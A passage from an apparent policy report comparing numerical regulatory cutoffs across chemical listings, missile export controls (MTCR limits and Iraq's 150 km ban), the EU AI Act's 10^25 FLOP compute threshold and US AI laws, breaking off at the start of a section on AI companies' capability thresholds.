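For both pitch and titanium dioxide, the committee's papers already contained a fact its calculation left out. An agency can guard against this by listing the assumptions behind each calculation and comparing them with what it has recorded about the substance. If the two conflict, it needs to explain why the calculation still holds. For pitch, the committee might have argued that enough of the most toxic constituents dissolve to harm fish anyway. If it had evidence for this, a few paragraphs of explanation might have prevented the annulment.

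The requirement has drawbacks. The consultation on titanium dioxide drew 514 comments, and any of them might have raised a factor that a court would later consider relevant. The requirement also tends to protect only against false positives. In all the EU cases here, including those on phenanthrene and the siloxanes, companies were challenging a finding of hazard. Such lawsuits do nothing about a dangerous chemical that the authorities decided not to list.

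Most international listing bodies are not subject to this kind of court review. A manufacturer cannot ask a judge to annul a Stockholm committee screening decision, which is why a decision of barely two pages on PFOS was enough. Canada's review board on D5 is another option, and it could re-examine the substance itself, which EU judges refuse to do. If members of the Stockholm committee overlook something like the solubility of pitch, another member, an observer or a government has to notice, and none of them can go to court to make the committee respond.

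## Missile limits: 300 km and 500 kg for exporters, 150 km for Iraq

Thirty-five governments follow the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a shared set of export guidelines and a shared list of controlled items that seven industrial countries announced in April 1987. No court or expert committee screens members' missile sales. The regime's central cutoff puts any rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km in Category I, which members have agreed to export only rarely.

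The regime is a political arrangement, not a treaty. Ford (2020), then the responsible American official, said in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that its members subscribe to "a series of political commitments". They carry these out through their own export laws, and under the MTCR guidelines each sale remains the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021), no member can veto another's sale and the regime has no penalties, although American law requires sanctions against some sellers.

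### The weight of a bomb and the size of Korea

The 300 km and 500 kg limits come from a US Defense Department working group that met in June 1983 to define a "nuclear-capable missile". *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, quotes an account by Richard Speier, an American negotiator who later wrote a history of the talks. A staff member at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg, and the group settled on 500 kg. For the range, it looked at Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. An army there would need a range of about 300 km to keep its launchers well behind the front line and hit targets well beyond it.

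The 300 km and 500 kg limits are proxies, like a half-life or a BCF. The working group based them on how heavy a bomb would be and how far away its target was, whereas regulators who set the higher chemical cutoffs mostly started from pollutants they already wanted to control. The missile limits therefore rest on assumptions that anyone can check and that governments could revise if bombs became lighter. The group chose a payload near the bottom of the Livermore estimate, accepting some false positives in order to miss fewer usable weapons.

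The group had proposed a third figure, for accuracy. A missile that usually landed more than about 10 km from its aim point would do much less damage to a city, even with a nuclear warhead. The regime's current definition of Category I missiles has no accuracy figure, so it also includes very inaccurate missiles.

Governments can still approve exports above the cutoff, but they apply a "strong presumption to deny" to Category I items, whatever the buyer wants them for. Approval requires binding assurances from the buyer's government, and governments have agreed not to export the factories that make these items. Category II covers less sensitive items, such as engines, propellants and guidance parts, many of which have civilian uses. Governments review those sales case by case, considering factors such as the buyer's missile programme, the stated use and the risk of theft by terrorists. The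 cutoff therefore determines how strong the case for a sale must be, and officials judge whether the buyer has met that standard.

### One missile on both sides of the line

A missile does not have a single range, because it flies further with a lighter load. The rocket equation gives the speed a rocket gains by burning its propellant:

*v* = *c* × ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

Here *c* is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ is the rocket's mass at launch, *m*₁ is its mass when the propellant runs out, and ln is the natural logarithm. The payload is part of both masses, so reducing it raises the ratio *m*₀/*m*₁ and therefore the rocket's speed.

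Suppose a missile weighs 1,500 kg without propellant or payload, holds 3,500 kg of propellant and has an exhaust speed of 2,256 metres per second. Gravity and air resistance reduce its speed by 500 metres per second on the way up. Over flat ground, an object launched at speed *v* and the best angle travels *v*²/*g*, where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared.

With a 1,000 kg payload, the missile weighs 6,000 kg at launch and 2,500 kg at the end of the burn, a ratio of 2.4. The equation gives a speed of 1,975 metres per second, or 1,475 after losses, and the range is about 222 km. With a 500 kg payload, the weights are 5,500 kg and 2,000 kg, a ratio of 2.75. The speed after losses is then 1,782 metres per second, and the range is about 324 km.

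| Payload | Mass ratio | Speed after losses | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 2.40 | 1,475 m/s | 222 km |
| 750 kg | 2.56 | 1,617 m/s | 266 km |
| 600 kg | 2.67 | 1,713 m/s | 299 km |
| 500 kg | 2.75 | 1,782 m/s | 324 km |
| 250 kg | 3.00 | 1,978 m/s | 399 km |

The calculation is rough because it ignores the distance covered while the engine burns and assumes the same losses for every payload. It also leaves out the curve of the earth, which would add a few per cent to the range. But the pattern holds for any rocket. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise this one as a 222 km missile with a one-tonne warhead, which sounds well short of the cutoff, and the buyer could turn it into a Category I missile by fitting a lighter warhead.

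Governments in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) judge a missile by what it could do, which they call its inherent capability. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) requires them to account for the trade-off between range and payload. They calculate range with full tanks, no wind and the trajectory that carries the missile furthest, and they ignore operating restrictions. For a drone they use the one-way distance at the most economical speed and height. A reconnaissance drone that flies 200 km out and 200 km back therefore has a range of at least 400 km, even if its radio link works only to 150 km.

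These conventions serve the same purpose as ECHA's 12°C reference temperature for half-lives. They let two governments reach the same answer about the same design, and stop a seller from choosing the conditions that suit it. Applying them requires more information than a sales brochure contains. FAS's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter of a handbook on the regime, warns that inherent capability may differ significantly from the manufacturer's specifications and can be harder to determine for a drone than for a ballistic missile.

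### The judgment clause of 1993

A cutoff of 500 kg made sense for nuclear weapons, which need a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium. Chemical and biological weapons have no comparable minimum weight. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for several kinds of missile, and the regime's members decided that their cutoff excluded too many missiles.

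*The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) describes the three changes that the regime's members made in 1992 and 1993. They widened its purpose from nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction. They added Item 19 to Category II, which covers missiles and drones with a range of 300 km or more, regardless of payload. They also extended the strong presumption of denial to any missile, listed or not, if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends to use it for such weapons. The government must base that judgment on "all available, persuasive information", a phrase that appears in both the January 1993 text reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) and today's guidelines.

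The changes affect different missiles. One that can carry 100 kg for 350 km was outside the original cutoff for complete missiles, but Item 19 now requires a licence to export it. One that can carry 300 kg for 200 km falls below both the original cutoff and Item 19's. But if officials conclude that the buyer plans to fill it with nerve gas, they are supposed to refuse the sale as firmly as if it were a Scud, the Soviet missile that prompted much of the concern in the 1980s.

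Like the open clauses in the Stockholm Convention, the new clause only widens the criterion. A seller can't use it to argue that a large missile falls outside Category I because the customer is peaceful, since the presumption of denial in that category applies regardless of purpose.

The Arms Control Association points out that the change gave members a harder and more subjective task. Besides assessing what a missile or drone could do, they now had to judge what its buyer intended, and they had to do this for many more missiles and drones. Each government makes that judgment alone, often using secret intelligence, about a sale from which its own companies would profit. No government publishes its reasoning, as ECHA did for PFHpA, so outsiders have little chance of learning that an official trusted a buyer too much. The numerical cutoff is cruder, but other members can at least compare a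 sale with it.

### Drones that the cutoff treats as missiles

The regime has covered drones from the beginning, and its definition of Category I names cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones. The regime exempts manned aircraft, regardless of range or payload. An American company therefore faced an ordinary arms export review if it wanted to sell an F-16 fighter, but the presumption of denial if it wanted to sell a large surveillance drone. The cutoff is over-inclusive here because range and payload do not distinguish a cruise missile from a slow drone that returns to base.

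American officials wanted to fix this by adding a speed cutoff. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) traces the effort back to a 2017 white paper. In March 2018 the United States proposed moving some drones to Category II if their top speed was below a set value, and it revised the proposal several times in response to other members. Changing the list takes consensus, but in July 2020 the United States announced on its own that it would treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not exceed 800 km per hour. Affected models included the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. The members' list, as revised in March 2024, still had no speed figure in its definition of Category I drones.

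In January 2025, a Biden administration memorandum allowed case-by-case support for some Category I exports, including missiles, to partners with strong export controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*, a law firm's summary, notes that the memorandum excluded complete production facilities. In September the Trump administration went much further for drones. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, reports that the State Department would now review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reports that the immediate effect was to allow the export of more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers to Saudi Arabia.

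The 2020 policy kept the regime's categories and moved some drones between them. The 2025 policy is hard to reconcile with the text, since the list names reconnaissance drones and the guidelines exempt only manned aircraft, so calling it a "reinterpretation" understates the change. But no court can rule on whether the policy complies. The guidelines also already let a government approve any Category I sale on rare occasions if it accepts responsibility for how the buyer uses the item, so the United States mainly gave up its promise to keep such sales rare.

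Some experts have warned for at least 25 years that a hostile buyer could convert drones into cruise missiles or use them to spread chemical agents, but two RAND reports, from 2014 and 2018, played down the risk. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, was more worried about the precedent. He argued in 2018 that loosening the rules for drones could help justify loosening them for conventionally armed missiles, which armies are also using more. The January 2025 memorandum gives his argument some support.

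The US Commerce Department, which controls exports of civilian and some military drones, still uses the original 300 km and 500 kg figures to classify drones, a year after another department stopped using them to refuse exports. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Updates Export Controls for Certain UAVs* explains that in January 2026 Commerce made certain long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones eligible for a licence exception, but only if they could not carry 500 kg for 300 km. A second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), took effect on 13 August. It relaxed controls on many drones that can stay in the air for less than three hours, where the old limit was 30 minutes. According to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, the rule kept missile-technology controls on any drone with a range of 300 km or more.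 It also kept the 500 kg and 300 km condition on the licence exception.

### Iraq's 150 km limit

Iraq faced a stricter, legally binding limit. After the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 prohibited it from having ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 km. The resolution set no payload, so Iraq could not claim that a missile complied by citing its shorter range with a heavy warhead. As NTI's *Iraq Missile Overview* notes, the resolution left Iraq its engineers and much of its industrial base. It also left Iraq a legal reason to keep building missiles up to the limit.

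Range is difficult to inspect because a government can hold few test flights or cut them short, and inspectors may not be there to watch. UNSCOM, the UN inspection body in Iraq in the 1990s, therefore added limits on things its inspectors could see in a factory. In a 1994 letter, UNSCOM's chairman directed Iraq to keep its missiles under 600 mm in diameter. Another letter, in November 1997, barred Iraq from using the engines of certain anti-aircraft missiles in ballistic missiles.

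The diameter limit works because a missile is mostly a tube of propellant, and the volume of a tube grows with the square of its diameter. At the same length, a missile 760 mm across holds about 1.6 times as much propellant as one of 600 mm and 2.3 times as much as one of 500 mm. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's al-Samoud* (2003), which Speier also wrote, cites a former inspector's estimate that the 760 mm missile could fly nearly twice as far as the 500 mm one. An inspector can check the diameter with only a tape measure. The drawback is that the limit adds a second proxy to the first, which could rule out a harmless design. According to NTI, Iraqi engineers widened their missile partly to make it fly more stably.

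Iraq developed the Al Samoud 2, a missile 760 mm in diameter, while inspectors were out of the country from late 1998 to 2002. The missile used the engine of the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. When inspectors returned, Iraq told them its range would stay below 150 km. *The Great Iraqi Missile Mystery* (Cordesman, 2003) quotes Hans Blix, who led the new inspection body, UNMOVIC, telling the Security Council on 27 January 2003 that the Al Samoud 2 had flown up to 183 km in tests and another missile, the Al Fatah, up to 161 km. NTI counts at least 13 Al Samoud 2 tests beyond the limit.

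Blix called both missiles "prima facie cases" of banned weapons rather than treating those flights as proof. He asked Iraq to stop the tests and said further technical work was necessary. The caution makes sense, because a test records how far one missile went on one day with one load. A prototype with a light dummy warhead will fly farther than the version that soldiers receive. Tests can also understate a missile's range. Iraq had secretly built a missile called the J-1 in the early 1990s and said its longest test flight was 134 km, inside the limit. UNSCOM analysed the design and concluded that it was inherently capable of more than 150 km.

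In February 2003 UNMOVIC's missile experts met for two days with experts from several governments. They had data from Iraq on both missiles. An engineer who knows a missile's mass, thrust, burning time and shape can simulate its flight on a computer, calculating its speed and height moment by moment. The method is the same as in the worked example above, except that the computer calculates the losses to gravity and air. The simulation gives the range of the design, regardless of the owner's stated intentions, and requires no further launches.

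The experts concluded unanimously that both declared variants of the Al Samoud 2 could exceed 150 km, and Blix told the Council on 14 February that Iraq was not allowed to have them. They reached no conclusion on the Al Fatah, which had also flown beyond the limit, because they needed Iraq to clarify its data. The design data therefore counted for more than the flight record in all three cases. Like the oil companies in the phenanthrene case, Iraq had supplied the evidence that decided the matter against it, so it could hardly dispute the figures.

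Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, said there was "no serious violation". The range exceeded the limit by 22%. Under a looser standard, such as a ban on missiles that threaten the region, he might have had an argument, because even a legal 150 km missile could reach targets throughout Kuwait. Speier replied that 22% more range would let Iraq hide its launchers in an area nearly 50% larger and still hit the same target, since area grows with the square of the distance. Because the limit was numerical, the experts could leave that debate unsettled and decide only whether the range was above 150 km.

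The UN ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles and supervised the destruction of 72 of them, along with three launchers. The work was unfinished when the inspectors had to leave before the American-led invasion in March. Cordesman counted 76 known missiles and thought the true total was nearer 100.

Iraq's limit had advantages that the export regime lacks. It applied to one country, which had lost a war, and inspectors could enter its factories and add checkable sub-limits as they learned more. In Schauer's terms, they were making further rules within their mandate. Chemical treaties and export arrangements rarely give anyone that much power.

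### Building to the limit

A published cutoff lets engineers design a missile to fall just under it. UNSCOM noted that the missile Iraq was openly developing in the 1990s had a range just below 150 km, and that a larger engine, also under development, could have increased its power substantially. The export cutoff has had a similar effect. Russia advertises the export version of its Iskander missile at 280 km with a 480 kg warhead, just under the 300 km and 500 kg limits.

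In the worked example, reducing the propellant by about 5%, from 3,500 kg to 3,330 kg, cuts the range with a 500 kg payload from 324 km to 299 km, which takes the missile out of Category I. But with a 450 kg payload, the lightest in the Livermore estimate, the smaller missile flies about 311 km. A buyer with a slightly lighter bomb than the working group expected would lose almost nothing. The manufacturer still has to build smaller tanks, because governments calculate range with full tanks and would not accept a promise to leave them partly empty.

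Buyers can also alter a missile after delivery. Iraq's Scud-B missiles had a range of 300 km, half the distance from the border to Tehran. Its technicians cut the fuel tanks open, added a section to each and lightened the warhead. By 1988 they had a missile that flew 650 km, though it often broke up on the way down. Inherent capability covers only the missile as it stands, so it leaves out what later modifications could achieve. The guidelines address this risk by having the buyer's government promise not to modify the item without the seller's consent.

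Missiles just under the cutoff can still be useful weapons. Delory (2011), in *The dynamics of missile proliferation in the Middle East and North Africa*, observed that heavy guided rockets such as the American ATACMS fall below the cutoff but are nearly as capable on the battlefield as short-range ballistic missiles. This is a problem only if the aim is to limit missiles in general. A guided rocket with a small warhead is a poor substitute for an army that wants to deliver an early, heavy nuclear weapon, so the cutoff partly serves its purpose by steering buyers towards such rockets.

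South Korea's missile limits changed with its needs. Under agreements with the United States, it accepted a maximum range of 180 km in 1979, then 300 km, and then 800 km with a 500 kg payload in 2012, enough to reach all of North Korea. The two governments dropped the limits in 2021. At each step, the limit reflected what Washington would tolerate from an ally under threat and was no longer an estimate of what made a missile dangerous.

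### What the export cutoff achieved

Spector credits diplomacy based on the regime's standards with helping to end the Condor II, a joint missile project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq, and programmes in Brazil, South Africa and Taiwan. Several Eastern European countries also destroyed their Category I missiles. He acknowledges that most of these governments had other reasons, including new leaders, better relations with their neighbours and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Still, the cutoff gave diplomats a specific demand to make. The United States could require a country that wanted to join to give up every missile over the limit, and both sides knew which missiles those were.

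The regime's precise list was also easy to reuse. The Security Council used it to define the items covered when it banned sales of missile technology to North Korea and placed restrictions on sales to Iran. These resolutions made the voluntary list part of binding law.

Delory found that by the 1990s most industrial suppliers had nearly stopped selling complete missiles above the cutoff. Countries that could no longer buy from Russia or China, including Syria, Iran, Libya and Egypt, turned mainly to North Korea. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea later fielded missiles with ranges over 1,000 km. A better cutoff would not have prevented this, because the sellers were outside the regime. The cutoff worked while the countries that could make such missiles were few and mostly agreed.

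Tom Karako writes in a CSIS paper that a missile programme was once the best single sign that a country wanted nuclear weapons, because an inaccurate missile was of little use without a very large warhead. Precise guidance has changed that, and armies now buy long-range missiles to hit particular buildings. Range and payload still measure whether a missile could carry a nuclear weapon, but if he is right, they are now a much weaker sign that its owner wants one. The cutoff also caught some purely defensive weapons. It held up foreign sales of Israel's Arrow 3, which shoots down ballistic missiles, on the theory that a buyer could turn its booster into an offensive missile.

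Karako would replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies and keep the list for everyone else, so the decision would depend more on the buyer than on the missile. But governments can misjudge buyers too. In 1978 Taiwan tested the Ching Feng, a ballistic missile it had allegedly developed from American technology and designs supplied by Israel. Karako himself calls this an early sign that missiles given to allies could be difficult to contain.

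## Training compute: the EU AI Act's number and its list of other criteria

Laws on artificial intelligence also rely on a number that engineers can calculate in advance. This number, training compute, is the count of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies it to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of serious harm across the EU's market or society.

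The company that puts such a model on the EU market (its "provider") must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but it does not need permission to release it. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

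### Departing from the number in both directions

Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the cutoff or learning that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) advise providers to submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

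Safety measures do not help a provider at this stage, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses a systemic risk, which the safeguards then reduce. EU judges similarly separated hazard from risk when they disregarded how siloxanes behave after release.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the cutoff, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists seven things for it to consider:

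- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how independently the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission must presume to be high at 10,000 registered business users
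- the number of registered end users

The legislators gave these criteria no weights. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", which does not solve the problem Diver saw in lists of factors. The list also mixes measures of a model's ability with measures of how widely it is used. A mediocre model with 10,000 business customers meets the presumption about reach, though the Commission need not designate it on that basis alone.

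The Stockholm Convention's open clauses can only widen a criterion, whereas the AI Act lets a provider argue for an exception above the cutoff and lets the Commission add models below it. This seems fairer to providers, but the Commission's route is harder to use. Providers above the cutoff have a clear incentive to argue their case, while those below it normally have no duty to notify the Commission, according to the Commission itself, so someone else has to notice the model.

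The Commission can apply the other criteria on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The panel had a chair and vice-chair by November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an internal document put further work on the designation criteria among the Commission's low priorities for the year. For now, most classifications probably depend on the compute threshold.

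A designated provider is in a better position than the companies that tried to get phenanthrene off the EU's Candidate List. Six months after designation, it can ask the Commission for a reassessment. The Commission must consider the request if it contains new reasons, but may still decline to reassess.

### Estimating the compute

The European Commission suggests two ways to estimate training compute. The first uses the hardware:

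compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve. It is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, on 16,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 35% utilisation, the total is

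16,000 × 2,592,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.45 × 10^25

which is above the cutoff. At 20% utilisation, the same chips running for the same month perform 8.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below it. The result changes sides at about 24%. An outsider who knows how many chips the company has, and even how long it ran them, still cannot tell whether the model is over the line.

The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8.3 × 10^24 operations might have used as much as 1.08 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true value could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold. This uncertainty is much smaller than that in soil half-lives, but it matters because the duties depend on which side the model falls.

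The second method counts the operations that training requires. For many language models, this is about six per parameter per token (a word or part of a word in the training text). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens requires 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

### What goes into the total

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities. Its guidelines then make exceptions.

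| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Main training run, and later training by the same provider | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider throws away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model that teaches this one (distillation) | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores another model's answers | No |
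| Safety tests and failed experiments | No |
| Further training by a different company | Only if it exceeds a third of the original model's compute |

The Commission's examples don't include reinforcement learning, although developers now rely on it heavily. A model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The compute used to adjust the model clearly counts, because the Commission includes all compute that directly updates the parameters. The compute used to generate the attempts probably counts too, since they resemble private synthetic data. If a company uses 8 × 10^24 operations on the main run and 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, its duties depend on whether more than two-thirds of the reinforcement learning compute counts toward the Act's 10^25 threshold.

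The exception for distillation is more important. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model with 500 billion parameters, then has it generate 5 trillion tokens of private training text. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the text takes 5 × 10^24 operations. The company then trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including that text, which takes another 4.5 × 10^24. The small model's total is 9.5 × 10^24, just under the cutoff. If the large model's training counted, the total would be almost 6 × 10^25.

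Leaving out the teacher model's training compute avoids counting one large training run again in every small model that learned from it, however weak those models are. The small model also usually performs worse than its teacher. But the exception makes training compute least informative for models that get their abilities from another model, and the Commission would have to use designation to cover the strong ones.

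Under the one-third rule, if the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations, another company can add up to 2 × 10^25 without normally becoming a provider. That is twice the cutoff for a model trained from scratch. The Commission reasons that a larger model needs more compute for the same degree of change. It calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could still treat a company that makes a smaller but significant change as a new provider.

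### The case for compute

The strongest argument for a compute threshold is that developers can apply it before training. They have to book their chips in advance, so they can tell the Commission beforehand that a model will exceed the threshold. Tests of dangerous abilities can't be run until there is a model to test, and a laboratory needs months to estimate the half-life of a long-lived chemical. Training compute is also easy to calculate, which matters if many companies have to check it.

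Compute is also fairly hard to hide. The 16,000 chips in the example would draw about 11 megawatts at 700 watts each, before any cooling. Using that many chips leaves purchase records, electricity bills and often a contract with a cloud company. A large undeclared run is therefore risky, though an inspector would still need the company's records to establish how heavily the chips were used. Runs also become easier to hide as chips improve, since the same run needs only a quarter as many chips if each is four times as fast.

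Finally, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, calls training compute a useful proxy for ability because models trained with more of it tend to do better on benchmarks. As with log Kow, the link holds on average but is a weaker guide to individual cases.

A false positive also does little harm, because crossing the line leads to testing and paperwork rather than a ban. The EU can therefore justify a low cutoff by the reasoning EPA used for its reporting rules.

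### What the number misses

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 37 billion of the model's parameters for each one. The Commission's formula gives roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the cutoff. R1, which DeepSeek made from V3 mainly by reinforcement learning and released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. R1 was therefore probably well under the EU's cutoff even though it was near the front of the field.

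Small models can also learn from large ones with very little compute. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues further trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. The resulting model beat o1-preview, an early version of o1, on competition mathematics. The extra training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which is at most about 2.5 × 10^19 operations. Training the original model took far more, and competition mathematics is a narrow test, but the extra training that produced this improvement would barely change a compute count.

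Part of that improvement came when the researchers made the model reason for longer before answering. Compute used to run the model doesn't count toward the training total. A training count therefore has the same weakness as a missile's range without a stated payload, because what the model can do depends partly on how the buyer runs it. Missile exporters dealt with this by agreeing on standard conditions, but AI regulators have no equivalent. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6 times. The difference presumably came from greater efficiency.

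CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, objects more generally that cutoffs based on compute alone move the Act away from its original aim of treating all technologies alike. That is true, but the same objection applies to the BCF and most other numerical cutoffs.

### Whether to raise the cutoff or lower it

According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the legislators chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were making. Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi expected tens more within months.

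The Commission can change the number by a delegated act, which it adopts alone but which the European Parliament or the member governments can block. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher figure to spare their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. But the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, and the figure was still 10^25 that July, after other amendments to the Act (European Commission, *Article 51*).

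A compute threshold meant to identify the leading models has to rise as they grow, while one meant to identify models above a fixed level of danger has to fall, because better methods reach that level with less compute. If the compute needed halves every year, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026. The Act's definition implies a rising threshold, since it compares a model with the most advanced ones. But a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2023 remains as dangerous when stronger models appear, unless defences have improved.

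Providers' right to contest a classification can soften the effect of an outdated cutoff. A company whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations can reasonably object that the model is far behind the leading ones, and the European Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the cutoff. But if dozens of companies object, the cutoff saves the Commission much less work than it is supposed to.

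The Commission's separate figure for what counts as a general-purpose model rose tenfold between the draft and final guidelines, from 10^22 to 10^23 operations, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes. Officials had based the draft figure partly on small models from universities and non-profit groups, then decided that these were unrepresentative. The eight models they kept range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23, so one falls below the final figure. The Commission treats this figure as a rule of thumb, and a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose.

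### Numbers in other laws and draft treaties

American rules have mostly used a cutoff of 10^26, ten times the EU's figure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set that number, along with a cutoff of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order let the commerce secretary revise both. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California kept 10^26 in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act expressly counts compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, while the Commission's guidelines leave open whether to count it.

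New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26. The version the legislature passed in June would have covered a model distilled from a larger one if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. This provision addressed the gap in the EU's count by using cost as a second proxy. Hochul signed the act after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

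The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in Congress in September 2025, also uses 10^26. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three more ambitious proposals that have not yet become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Such a regulator would need a compute figure only to choose which models to examine, so an imperfect figure would do less damage.

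The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants governments to halt the race towards superhuman AI, published a draft treaty in 2025 with far lower limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Governments would monitor runs from 10^22 upwards and track clusters of more than 16 advanced chips. At 35% utilisation, 16 chips like those in the example would need nearly six years to reach 10^24. The chip threshold therefore helps enforce the training limit, much as UN inspectors in Iraq used a missile's diameter to police its range.

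| Instrument | Main cutoff | Consequence of crossing it | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Testing, reporting and security duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California | 10^26 | Transparency and reporting duties, heavier for companies with revenue over $500 million | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |
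| New York | 10^26 | Similar duties from January 2027 | The legislature |
| Draft treaty | 10^24 | Ban | A technical body under the treaty |

The draft treaty combines the strictest consequence with the lowest cutoff, the reverse of EPA's approach to chemicals. Its drafters think that missing a dangerous model could be catastrophic, so they accept many false positives. A government that doubts that assumption would see the treaty as a ban on ordinary research. The choice of who may revise the cutoff also matters more in the treaty than in California, because better methods would make a fixed ban weaker every year.

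The United States has already tried to keep a limit on computing power up to date. In 1996 it required a licence to sell computers rated above 7,000 million theoretical operations per second to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Because ordinary machines kept catching up, it raised the figure to 12,300 in 1999, to 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, to 85,000 in 2001 and to 190,000 in 2002, 27 times the original. In 1999 Apple advertised a new desktop computer by boasting that the government classed it as a weapon. Congress had slowed the increases in 1997 by requiring the president to wait 180 days before one took effect, a period it later cut to 60. Buyers could also link many small computers to do the work of a large one, which a limit on single machines did not cover. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced the rating with a different formula.

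## Dangerous capability thresholds at AI companies: test scores and overall judgment

A compute figure can at best identify which models are worth examining. Someone still has to find out what those models can do, and so far the companies that build them have mostly done this themselves. The leading companies have published safety frameworks built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most describe such thresholds and check test results against them.

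### Descriptions, with scores as evidence

The table paraphrases the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's framework (updated September 2025).

| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
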